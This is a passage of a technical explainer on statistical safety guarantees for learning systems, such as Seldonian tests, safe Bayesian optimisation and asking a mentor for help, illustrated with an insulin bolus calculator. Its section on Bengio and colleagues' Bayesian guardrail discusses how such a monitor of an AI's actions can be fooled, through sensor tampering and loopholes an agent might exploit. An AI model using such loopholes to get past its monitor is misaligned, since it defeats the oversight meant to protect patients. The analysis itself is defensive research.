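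The proof covers a single test, but the algorithm may test many candidates before one passes, which raises the risk that an unsafe policy passes by chance. The effect is probably small in practice. To pass, a policy must succeed in well over 1,000 scenarios in a row, and one that fails in slightly more than 1% of scenarios would pass less than 0.005% of the time. The algorithm could test about 230 such policies before the chance of passing any of them reached 1%.

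SMC-ES found policies that passed on all 12 simulated robot tasks, including six with a strict speed limit. It also succeeded on noisy versions of the same tasks. By contrast, 19 of 25 publicly available policies trained with other methods failed the safety part of the test. But SMC-ES needs more computation. Training the humanoid policy took nearly 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, which Curcio and colleagues estimate would be about 10,900 hours on one processor. The standard methods took between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics card.

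These are strong results for simulated robots, but the researchers leave the transfer to real ones for future work. The noisy versions included random errors in the sensors and motors, with a standard deviation of 1%, so the guarantee covers only errors of that size and kind. A worn joint or a wet floor may affect the robot quite differently.

### Adding the gap to the bound

Suppose somebody has shown that a policy's harm rate in the simulator, h_sim(θ), differs from its real harm rate by at most κ. If the safety test gives an upper bound U on the simulated rate, then

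h(θ) ≤ h_sim(θ) + κ ≤ U + κ,

with the same confidence as U. An upper bound of 6% in simulation and a gap of up to 5 percentage points therefore give 11%, and the policy fails the doctor's 10% limit. Simulating more days won't help if the simulated harm rate really is about 6%. She needs either a policy with a bound of at most 5% in the simulator or a more accurate simulator. With a gap of 10 points or more, even a policy that never caused harm in simulation would fail to meet her limit with any margin to spare.

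If κ is estimated from data, the estimate may be wrong too, and the probability of that adds to the test's failure probability. The doctor could allow 2.5% for each to keep the total at 5%.

Finding κ, the bound on the gap between the simulator and real patients, is harder. The doctor could compare the two under the old policy, but that measures the gap only for the old policy. If the new policy gives larger doses, it may take patients into conditions that the simulator models badly. The search makes this worse because it favours policies that do well in simulation, including those that do well only because of the simulator's mistakes. The bound therefore has to hold for every policy the search could return. Measuring the gap for the chosen policy alone would require real days of treatment under that policy, which she doesn't have.

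When a harm is rare, its rate in the simulator must be very close to its real rate. For example, a simulator used to show that fewer than one trip in a million ends in a death would have to match the real death rate to within one in a million. A useful bound on the difference between the two rates is much more plausible for mild and common harms.

### Errors in the records

So far this section has assumed that the borrowed records are accurate. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied what happens when they aren't. They point out that the guarantees of these algorithms assume data without errors, missing entries or malicious changes. They modelled the worst changes an attacker could make and found that a couple of Seldonian methods were extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted records. They also proposed a more robust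 algorithm and demonstrated it on problems that included simulated diabetes treatment.

Importance sampling partly explains this sensitivity. An error in a record with a weight of 4 shifts the estimate four times as much as the same error in a record with a weight of 1. When each record covers ten decisions and weights can reach a million, one wrong record may outweigh all the others. A confidence bound accounts only for unlucky draws of genuine data, so δ does not cover errors caused by false data.

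Honest mistakes can have the same effect as an attack. Suppose 55 of 500 days were harmful (11%), but the glucose record stopped on 25 of them when the patient went to hospital. A program that discards incomplete days would count 30 harmful days out of 475. The exact binomial bound would then be about 8.5%, and the policy would pass because its worst days are missing.

In its meta-review of the paper, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS suggested warning readers that a mathematical guarantee doesn't replace a field's own safety requirements, and that the diabetes treatment would still need medical oversight. A doctor reviewing the original records might ask what happened on those 25 days.

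## Replacing missing data with prior knowledge

A doctor with no records of a policy may still know something about it. She can express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible harm rates that she fixes before seeing any data. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every harm rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. But this prior gives only a 10% probability that the harm rate is at most 10%, and she wants 95%.

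### How much a prior has to contain

To reach 95% without data, she needs a prior that favours low harm rates. The Beta(1, b) family is convenient because a single number, b, controls how strongly it favours them:

Pr(h ≤ x) = 1 − (1 − x)^b.

With b = 1, this is the uniform prior. For a limit of 10%, the probability is 94.8% at b = 28 and 95.3% at b = 29, so she needs b = 29.

By Bayes' rule, each harm-free day adds 1 to b in a Beta(a, b) prior. A doctor who starts with the uniform prior and sees 28 harm-free days ends up with Beta(1, 29). If she starts with Beta(1, 29) instead, she assumes the equivalent of 28 harm-free days that she has not observed. The zero-failure formula requires 29 observed days, so the prior must represent about as much evidence as the batch would have supplied.

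She may well have evidence that could justify a strong prior, such as long experience with the same insulin in similar patients. But if she picks b = 29 because it gives 95%, she has assumed her conclusion. Choosing a neutral prior doesn't solve the problem either, because statisticians use more than one and they give different answers. Under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone who knows nothing, the probability of an acceptable harm rate is 20%, twice what it is under the uniform prior.

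With an unjustified prior, mistakes also take longer to discover. Suppose the patient has three harmful days in the first ten. A doctor who started from the uniform prior would put the probability of an acceptable harm rate at about 2%, while one who started from Beta(1, 29) would still put it at 56%.

### Using only the beliefs an expert can defend

Few experts could justify a complete prior distribution. An engineer might be 80% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, but have no view on the exact shape of the distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others, needs only such partial beliefs. Infinitely many priors are consistent with the engineer's belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being tested.

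Earlier work applied the method to systems such as nuclear protection software, where testers expect to see no failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) extends it to self-driving cars, which do fail in operation. The paper also contrasts two meanings of 95% confidence. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, a fleet with too high a death rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time. In the Bayesian version, 95% is the probability, given the test results, that the death rate is within the limit.

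The worst prior is easy to find when nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose engineers are confident, with probability c, that the harm rate is at most h₀, a goal stricter than the limit L. The worst prior puts all of c exactly at h₀, because a clean record is less likely there than at any lower rate. It puts the remaining 1 − c just above L, where a clean record is likelier than at any other unacceptable rate. After n harm-free trials, the confidence that the harm rate is within the limit is then

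c(1 − h₀)ⁿ / [c(1 − h₀)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − L)ⁿ].

Suppose the limit is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the engineers' goal is 0.01, about a hundredth of that. The table shows how many miles the cars would need to drive without a death for 95% confidence.

| Engineers' prior confidence in the goal | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
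| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Prior confidence of 90% replaces about three quarters of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount, provided that all the miles come from the same version of the software. A doctor who is 90% confident that the calculator's harm rate is at most 4% would need 12 harm-free days instead of 29.

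With no trials, however, the formula simply returns c. Engineers who want 95% confidence before the first mile must already have it.

The method also works poorly with vague beliefs. If the engineers are 90% confident only that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, then h₀ equals L, and the worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the limit and 10% just above it. The engineers cannot distinguish these two rates with any amount of driving, so their confidence stays at 90%. For a clean record to raise it, they have to believe beforehand that the cars are probably safer than the limit requires.

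If the engineers think the death rate could be zero, a single death reduces their confidence to zero, because the worst prior puts their 90% on a rate of zero, which the death rules out. They therefore also need to set a lower limit on the death rate. With a limit of 0.001 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars need to drive about 711 million miles if one death occurs, ten times the distance needed with none.

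These figures assume that the miles are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and reports that failures can allow confidence to grow to 1. If a long series of tests produces no failures, the reason may be only that the tests were nearly identical, and a failure among many successes is evidence against that.

### From one safe dose to its neighbours

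So far the doctor's beliefs have concerned the harm rate of one policy. She may also know how the harm rates of different policies are related. Suppose a dose of 4 units causes low blood sugar on 4% of days, and each additional unit adds at most 2 percentage points. For a dose of x units, with x at least 4,

h(x) ≤ 4% + 2% · (x − 4).

The right-hand side reaches 10% at 7 units. Doses from 4 to 7 units therefore meet her limit, even if this patient has never tried most of them.

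She needs evidence for the 4% figure, which an ordinary safety test could provide. If the test shows only that 4 units are harmful on at most 8% of days, she can go no higher than 5 units. The assumption that each extra unit adds 2 points is harder to support. If each unit actually adds 4 points, a dose of 7 units is harmful on 16% of days. She could not discover this error by recording more days on 4 units, because those records contain nothing about higher doses.

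SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a system by trial and error, turns this reasoning into a procedure. It starts from a seed, a set of settings that the user already knows to be safe. After each trial, it updates its estimates and adds every setting that it can now show to be safe. In the doctor's terms, a dose x joins the safe set if some dose x′ already in the set satisfies

u(x′) + K · |x − x′| ≤ 10%,

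where u(x′) is an upper confidence bound on the harm rate at x′ and K is the steepest possible rise per unit. The algorithm then tries either a dose that might be the best one in the set or a dose whose result might enlarge the set.

The bounds come from a Gaussian process, which is a prior over curves relating dose to harm rate. Under this prior, similar doses tend to have similar harm rates. Each trial narrows the range of plausible harm rates at the dose tried and, to a lesser extent, at nearby doses.

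*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applies this approach to robots, proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the algorithm tries satisfies every constraint. This covers harm done while gathering data, which the Seldonian guarantee does not. But the theorem assumes that somebody already knows one safe setting to use as the seed.

In their 2019 supplement, Thomas and colleagues discuss work by Berkenkamp and others that uses Gaussian processes to tune a controller while keeping it out of unsafe states. They call it quasi-Seldonian and note that its developers worked independently of them. The label fits because the guarantee depends on a smoothness assumption that may be false.

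### When the curve is rougher than assumed

The theorem requires a limit on how large and how wiggly the unknown curve can be. Both are captured by a single number, the curve's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is the family of curves that goes with the chosen Gaussian process. The user supplies an upper bound B on this norm. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), B sets the width of the confidence intervals. With exact measurements, each interval is the estimate plus or minus B standard deviations.

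Suppose the estimated harm rate at 6 units is 6%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the doctor enters B = 2, the upper bound on the harm rate is 9%, and the algorithm is allowed to try the dose. Entering B = 4 raises the bound to 12%, which rules out the dose. If the doctor enters 2 but the true norm is 4, the patient could receive a dose that is harmful on 12% of days while the software reports at most 9%.

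A doctor has no obvious way to know whether 2 or 4 is correct. According to *PACSBO* (2024), too high a bound may make the algorithm overcautious, while too low a bound may lead to unsafe trials. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) points to numerical experiments in which an invalid bound led to significant safety violations, and concludes that nobody can currently ensure these algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on such a bound. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that implementations also tend to replace the theoretical intervals with rules of thumb, which invalidates the guarantees even if B is right.

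One remedy is to estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* does not need a norm bound fixed in advance, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) computes a new estimate at every step that, with high probability, is too high. This removes the guess, but the estimate is reliable only if curves that rise sharply just beyond the last dose tried are rare, because no finite set of measurements can rule them out. At a cold start, the estimate must also rely entirely on measurements from the seed.

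*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* instead drops the norm. Its algorithm, LoSBO, determines the safe set from a limit on how steeply the curve can rise and a constant that allows for measurement error. In experiments, LoSBO was safe and outperformed the best existing methods on several types of curve. A doctor could also judge its main assumption more easily, since she can ask colleagues how much one more unit of insulin might add to the risk. But a single day is either harmful or not, so as a measurement of a 4% harm rate it can be wrong by 96 percentage points. She would have to average many days at each dose before the method could try a new one.

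### Checking actions against every plausible theory

A prior can also assign probabilities to complete theories of how the world works. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use such a prior to design a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. They compare the task to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Nobody knows which one, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct member's.

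Some theories are far-fetched, so the guardrail consults only the plausible ones. It ranks all theories by their posterior, which is their probability given the data so far. A theory stays on the list if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. Let τ* be the true theory, P(τ*) its prior probability and x the proposed action. If α < δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

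Pr(harm | x, τ*) ≤ the largest Pr(harm | x, τ) among the theories τ on the list.

The proof works because misleading data are unlikely to lower the posterior of the true theory very far. The inverse of that posterior never rises on average, so the probability that the posterior ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Unless that happens, the true theory stays on the list, and the highest estimate is at least as high as the true one.

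This bound holds from the start, when the posterior is the prior. Suppose the doctor knows that 90% of patients are typical and 10% are sensitive. The factory settings are harmful on 5% of days for typical patients and 30% for sensitive ones, while a weaker setting is harmful on 1% and 8% of days, respectively. With δ at 5%, α must be below 0.5% to cover both types, so she picks 0.4%. On the first day, both theories are on the list. The guardrail blocks the factory settings because they could be harmful on 30% of days, which exceeds her limit, but it allows the weaker setting, which stays within the limit for both types. After 46 harm-free days on the weaker setting, the probability that the patient is sensitive has fallen below 0.4%, and the guardrail allows the factory settings too.

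The patient gets an acceptable policy on the first day and perhaps a better one later, without any earlier records of his own. This depends on the list of patient types being complete. For a third type, the weaker setting might be harmful on only 2% of days but the factory settings on 60%. Such a patient would probably look typical during the trial. If the doctor gave this type a prior probability of zero, no amount of data could raise that probability, and the guardrail might then allow the factory settings.

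Bengio and colleagues also derive a simpler bound for data that are independent and always come from the same distribution. It holds only after an unspecified amount of data has accumulated, so it can't help with a cold start.

One experiment tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions. Each theory was a list of ten zeros and ones that determined the average reward of every action, and all 1,024 lists had equal prior probability. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game, so pursuing high rewards was risky. With δ at 5%, the theorem requires an α below about 0.00005. As α approached zero, the guardrail blocked nearly every action, so the agent seldom caused an explosion but also earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler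 one that averages the risk over all theories.

A valid bound can therefore still leave the agent with almost no allowed actions. In the game, an episode ended when the guardrail had blocked every action, but a patient who needs insulin can't just stop treatment. At larger values of α, the guardrail still overestimated the risk of most actions, but it usually underestimated the risk of those with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

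Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its risk limit was 10% per action. A game could last 25 steps, and 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of causing an explosion. Similarly, the doctor's limit of 10% of days permits about three harmful days a month.

Another difficulty is that recorded harm can differ from actual harm. Suppose one theory describes when low blood sugar occurs and another describes when the glucose sensor reports it. While the sensor works, the two make identical predictions, so data can't show which is right. With a small enough α, both stay on the list. If tampering with the sensor is harmful under the correct theory, the guardrail can then block even the first attempt to tamper.

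For realistic problems, a neural network would have to estimate the posteriors. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for its errors, including loopholes that an agent might learn to exploit. They also have no limit on overcaution, and suggest addressing this with a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.

Later work develops the guardrail without settling these questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a "Scientist AI", a system built around a Bayesian model of the world, to estimate the risk of another AI's actions. Because conditional probabilities are undefined when the scenario they depend on has a probability of effectively zero, the paper suggests that the guardrail reject questions about such scenarios. This is sensible for a question-answering system, but a new system in a new setting will meet situations to which its model gave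 almost no probability.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a set amount or more compared with staying silent. Doubling the risk adds about 0.7 whether it starts at 1% or one in a million, so the rule is sensitive even to very small risks. But like any relative limit, it does not cap the baseline risk. If silence leaves a patient without a dose, a prediction can pass this test and still be followed by a harmful day more often than the doctor would accept.

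### The dispute over constraining beliefs

Thomas and colleagues considered putting the constraint on beliefs when they designed the Seldonian framework, and they rejected the idea. In that version, an algorithm could return any solution θ for which

B(θ is safe | D) ≥ 1 − δ,

where B measures how strongly the data D support the belief. They object that the set of permitted solutions would then be random, although the designer's goals are not. This seems a minor point, because the set of solutions that would pass a safety test is random too. Their more serious objection is that an algorithm choosing among many such solutions could return an unsafe one with probability up to min{1, δ|Θ|}.

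Whether this is right depends on how B is defined. The 2019 supplement refers to two definitions without giving them, but in the 2017 preprint Thomas and colleagues suggest either the likelihood, Pr(D | θ is safe), or one minus the likelihood of the data if θ is unsafe. They say the objection also applies to measures based on concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's. None of these is a posterior, which combines the likelihood with a prior.

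A Bayesian can reply that a correct posterior already accounts for the selection. Once the data are fixed, the returned solution is fixed as well, and its posterior probability of being unsafe is at most δ, because the algorithm considered no others. This is true for every possible batch, so it is also true on average:

Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) = E[Pr(g(a(D)) > 0 | D)] ≤ δ.

The number of solutions doesn't appear in this argument, but Pr now has a different meaning. In the Seldonian constraint, Pr is a probability over batches of data from one fixed world. Here, it is also averaged over worlds drawn from the prior.

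Suppose the doctor has 20 policies, each with a harm rate of either 5% (safe) or 15% (unsafe). Her prior treats the two rates as equally likely and the policies as independent. She has 60 days of records for each policy and accepts a policy if its posterior probability of being unsafe is at most 5%, which means at most three harmful days. A safe policy passes about 65% of the time, and an unsafe one about 1.5% of the time. If her prior is correct and she picks at random among the policies that pass, her pick is unsafe about 2% of the time, and adding more policies wouldn't raise that figure.

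Suppose all 20 policies are unsafe. At least one will pass about 26% of the time, and whichever one she picks will break her limit. Her failure probability is then about five times what she allowed, and it would approach 100% with more policies. Her prior gives this case a probability of about one in a million, so it hardly affects the average. But if all 20 policies came from the same faulty simulator, her assumption that they were independent was wrong, and the case may be quite likely. A better prior would have allowed for a shared flaw, and the poor records of the other 19 policies would then have counted against the one that passed.

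Thomas and colleagues are therefore right about the measures of belief they name, and right that a posterior can't give a user a guarantee that holds in every possible world. The Bayesian reply is correct if the prior reflects how often each kind of world occurs and the user cares about the average. A clinic that draws its patients from a well-studied population may meet both conditions. If the factory settings keep 96% of such patients within the clinic's limit, the clinic can use those settings from the first day and expect them to fail for 4% of patients, although failure is certain for each patient in that 4%.

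Thomas and colleagues list a Bayesian approach among the possible extensions of their framework. Anyone designing a Bayesian version would have to state whether δ refers to a known population, as it does in this clinic, or to an expert's opinion. If an expert is 95% sure that a new kind of system is safe, there is no population to check that figure against.

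## Asking a human before risky first actions

An expert who can't justify an estimate of how often a new system will cause harm may still know what to do in a particular case. A doctor, for example, can look at a patient's breakfast and choose an insulin dose. If a bolus calculator can ask her before it acts, it can learn to avoid a dangerous dose without anyone having to take it. Researchers call a person who answers such questions a mentor, and several have proved limits on how much harm a learner with a mentor does and how often it has to ask.

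### Traps

Most learning algorithms find out what an action does by trying it, which works only if they can recover from a bad result. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example in which they can't. A learner has two actions, a and b. In one world, a earns a reward of 1 every time, while using b even once leads to a state in which every later reward is 0. Kosoy calls this state of permanent loss a trap. In another world, a and b swap roles. By the empty-batch argument, any rule the learner follows does badly in at least one of the two worlds.

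Traps make a cold start worse because the learner can't use what it finds out. A doctor can use records from a month of mild low blood sugar to adjust a patient's dose, but the record of a fatal dose can't help that patient.

Guarantees for reinforcement learning usually rely on assumptions that exclude traps or limit how much they count. Some require that the learner can always get back to where it was. Others assume it is reset at regular intervals, or judge each new period only from the state it has already reached, so that falling into a trap counts against it only once. Kosoy points out that algorithms built for such guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter.

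An agent can also ask for help after a mistake. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained agents to detect states they could not leave by themselves, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table, and to request help once they were in one. This works when a person can undo the mistake, for example by picking up the object, but an agent that could give a fatal dose has to ask before it acts.

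### Asking about unfamiliar meals

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that may ask first. In each of T rounds, the calculator would see a meal x, described by n numbers such as its carbohydrates and the patient's blood sugar. It then either picks a dose or asks a clinician and follows her answer. Let μₜ(x, y) be the probability that dose y avoids a catastrophe in round t, meaning irreparable harm. (An ordinary day of low blood sugar, which the doctor's 10% limit covers, would not count.) The probability of getting through all T rounds is the product of these numbers, and the regret is

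R = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, π^m(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ),

where π^m is the clinician's policy and yₜ is the calculator's choice. A regret of 0.02 means that the calculator's chance of avoiding catastrophe is two percentage points lower than hers. The aim is for both the regret and the share of rounds with a question to approach zero as T grows. The calculator never observes μ, because a patient who survives a meal doesn't reveal how risky the dose was.

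To learn about meals it hasn't asked about, the calculator needs an assumption that Plaut and his co-authors call local generalisation:

|μₜ(x, π^m(x)) − μₜ(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The dose that the clinician chose for meal x′ is nearly as safe for a similar meal x as the right dose for x, and the possible difference in risk grows in proportion to the distance between the meals. Suppose she chose 6 units for 60 grams of carbohydrate and L is one in 100,000 per gram. Giving 6 units with 55 grams then adds at most five in 100,000 to the risk. But an error of that size at each of a patient's 1,095 meals a year would add up to a risk of about 5%, so the calculator's mistakes have to be rare as well as small.

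The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy that the clinician might be following. At each meal it draws one of these policies at random, according to the weights, and looks up the dose that policy would choose. If the clinician has already chosen that dose for a meal within a set distance of this one, the calculator gives it. Otherwise it asks the clinician. It also asks at random moments, and after each of those answers it lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.

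The calculator has no earlier answers at the first meal, so it always asks the clinician. After that, it gives a dose on its own only if the clinician has chosen the same dose for a similar meal. This is a sensible rule for a cold start, and a designer could adopt it without the theorems.

The rule depends on what counts as similar. If the calculator records only carbohydrates, a pizza looks the same as a bowl of rice with equal carbohydrates, although the fat in the pizza slows digestion. The calculator would then treat the patient's first pizza as a familiar meal and not ask. Plaut and his co-authors reply that the algorithm only has to measure how far a new case is from earlier ones, and that software for detecting unfamiliar inputs exists. In their follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) concede that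 the theory needs exact distances and that perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem.

### When the questions never stop

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalisation isn't enough by itself. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. In that worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

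The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is slightly risky in the middle of the section and safe at its edges, so an answer about one section doesn't help the learner with the next. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the wrong action adds at most one in 20,000 to the risk. But the learner asks no question in at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there, so it picks the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

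The questions can become rare if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. For example, the class of policies that give a larger dose whenever a meal exceeds some number of grams has a VC dimension of 1. For any single meal, some of these policies give the larger dose and others don't, but none gives it for the smaller of two meals and not for the larger. The class of policies in the proof with 10,000 sections has a VC dimension of 10,000.

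The inputs must also be spread out, so that no adversary can keep serving meals right at the threshold. Formally, no set of meals may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. (A stricter condition on the policies, finite Littlestone dimension, allows any sequence of meals, but even simple thresholds fail it.) With VC dimension d, the expected regret is then at most of order

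(dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · ln T,

and the number of questions also grows more slowly than T. The learner can therefore avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

These bounds are too loose to help a clinic. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and d, L, σ and the unstated constant all equal 1, the regret bound for a year of meals is 0.68 when one number describes each meal. The risk of catastrophe could then be 68 percentage points above the clinician's. With five numbers per meal, the bound is 3.7, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

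The 2025 paper improves the bound on questions, but regret falls more slowly. The share of rounds with a question shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows only that term, with all other factors set to 1.

| Numbers describing a meal | Share after one year | Meals until the share reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 31% | 1 million |
| 5 | 56% | 1 trillion |

One patient eats 10,000 meals in about nine years. These are worst-case figures, and a real calculator might ask the clinician far less often. But the questions taper off slowly because the clinician's answers have to cover the whole space of possible meals, which grows exponentially with the number of features. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest starting it with existing records, which would help where such records exist.

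### Actions that change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the learner with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs. But a bad dose at dinner changes the blood sugar that the calculator gets as input at breakfast. The follow-up lets each action affect the next state, never resets the learner, and compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

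The proof splits the shortfall in reward into two parts, one from reaching worse states than the mentor would and one from choosing worse actions in those states. A learner that is nearly as good as the mentor at avoiding catastrophe keeps both small. Its total shortfall over T steps is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem. Since that regret shrinks as T grows, the average shortfall per step approaches zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of its kind for irreversible environments with infinitely many states.

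The learner in both papers gets no feedback except the mentor's choices, so it can learn to match her but cannot discover that a different dose would work better.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that also learns from rewards and can outdo its mentor. The agent starts with a prior over possible worlds and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it lists worlds from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case value across those worlds.

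Suppose a patient is typical with probability 90%, sensitive with probability 8% and extremely sensitive with probability 2%. With β at 95%, the list contains the first two types. Suppose also that the standard dose has a value of 0.95 for typical patients and 0.70 for sensitive ones, while a lower dose has values of 0.85 and 0.80. The agent prefers the lower dose because its worst value across these two types is higher. The agent ignores the extremely sensitive type, which a β of 99% would add to the list.

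To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one world and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs and computes the mentor's value in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. If the mentor's value is 0.92, it exceeds the lower dose's worst-case value by 0.12. If the random amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, as in one of the paper's examples, the agent would defer only 6% of the time. So the agent may well choose the first dose itself, and the patient's safety then depends on the prior and β. The agent is certain to defer only when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

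The main safety theorem concerns things that have never happened. Let E be a kind of action without precedent, such as giving this patient a dose that would put him in a coma. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be an imaginary world that is identical until E happens and pays no reward afterwards. If the prior probability of μ_E is w(μ_E), then with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

the agent never causes E for the first time, however long it runs. Only the mentor might. Nobody has to define E beforehand, but the agent's set of possible worlds must include both μ and μ_E, which means that a program within the set's computing limits must be able to tell whether an action counts as E.

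The theorem holds because μ and μ_E make identical predictions until E happens, so no earlier data can favour one over the other. While μ_E is on the list, causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or, if every option has a worst-case value of zero, defers to a human. The guarantee fails only if misleading data lead the agent to drop μ_E from the list.

The required β depends heavily on the prior. If w(μ_E) is one in a million and the doctor permits a failure probability of 5%, β must be at least 99.999995%. Cohen and Hutter respond that the mentor could act alone for a while first, after which the agent would give the true world much more weight. This helps only up to a point, because the records fit μ and μ_E equally well and the ratio between their probabilities therefore never changes. If μ_E starts out 1,000 times less likely than μ, its probability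 stays below one in 1,000 however long the mentor acts, and β must still be above 99.995%.

The theorem also applies to harmless new events. At a high enough β, the agent won't be the first to try either a fatal dose or a better one, so the mentor has to try the better one first. Once a severe low has happened, even through the mentor's own choice, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't cause another.

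Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and its probability of deferring approaches zero. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns ½, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter give no rate for these results, and they say that no finite performance bounds are known for such general environments. Computing the agent's beliefs is also intractable unless the set of worlds is very simple.

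### Delegating to an imperfect adviser

Kosoy does give rates, but for a much smaller problem. Her agent has a finite list of N hypotheses, each pairing a possible world with a possible rule for how the adviser behaves. The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it, but takes an action only if the adviser would sometimes take it under every hypothesis not yet ruled out. Otherwise the adviser acts. The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every state must choose an optimal action with probability above some ε. An adviser who gives the best dose slightly more than 10% of the time, and otherwise gives worse doses that the patient can recover from, can therefore teach the agent to act almost optimally.

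Kosoy measures regret on a scale from 0 to 1, and her bound is

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions, t reflects the cost of recoverable errors, γ is the discount factor and C is an unspecified constant. With ten hypotheses, ten doses, an ε of 10%, C = 1 and t = 0, the bound drops below 1 only if the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), exceeds 46 million doses. That is about 42,000 years of meals. The result shows that delegation can overcome traps in principle, but not that it would do so within anyone's lifetime.

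### How these promises differ from a Seldonian one

A Seldonian guarantee is a probability over random batches of data, so it does not cover harm done while the data are being collected. The mentor guarantees cover the learning period, starting with the first action, which is their main advantage at a cold start.

These guarantees also average over different things. In Plaut and colleagues' catastrophe model, the regret is an average over the meals and the calculator's random choices. Cohen and Hutter's theorem is closer to the Seldonian form, with (1 − β)/w(μ_E) in place of δ. It holds in the true world, with the probability taken over everything that might happen to the agent there, if the prior gives enough weight to that world and its imaginary twin. Kosoy's main theorem averages over the hypotheses, and she obtains a guarantee for each one by accepting a bound N times as large.

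A guarantee relative to a mentor, like one relative to a baseline, doesn't cap the risk. If the clinician's doses carry a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per meal, her patient has a 10% chance of a catastrophe within a year, and a patient using a calculator with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there isn't one, it may be better to avoid the application. The doctor therefore needs evidence about the clinician, which may be easier to get than evidence about new software because the clinician has been treating patients for years.

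A Seldonian test also produces a number the doctor can use, such as an upper bound of 9.8% after 29 clean days. The mentor theorems give her growth rates with unknown constants, or a formula that depends on the prior probability of an imaginary world. The theorems are good reasons to build software that asks a human, but she couldn't use them to show a regulator how safe that software is.

### Mentors who are wrong, slow or absent

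The proofs allow some kinds of mentor error but not others. In both papers by Plaut and his co-authors, the mentor may be suboptimal but must follow a fixed rule. A clinician who consistently gives too much for pizza meets this requirement, and the calculator will copy her mistake, giving the same dose for similar meals without asking. Choosing 5 units for a meal on Monday and 6 for the same meal on Thursday would violate it. Kosoy's adviser may often choose poorly but must never enter a trap, so a clinician who made one fatal error in 100,000 doses would not qualify.

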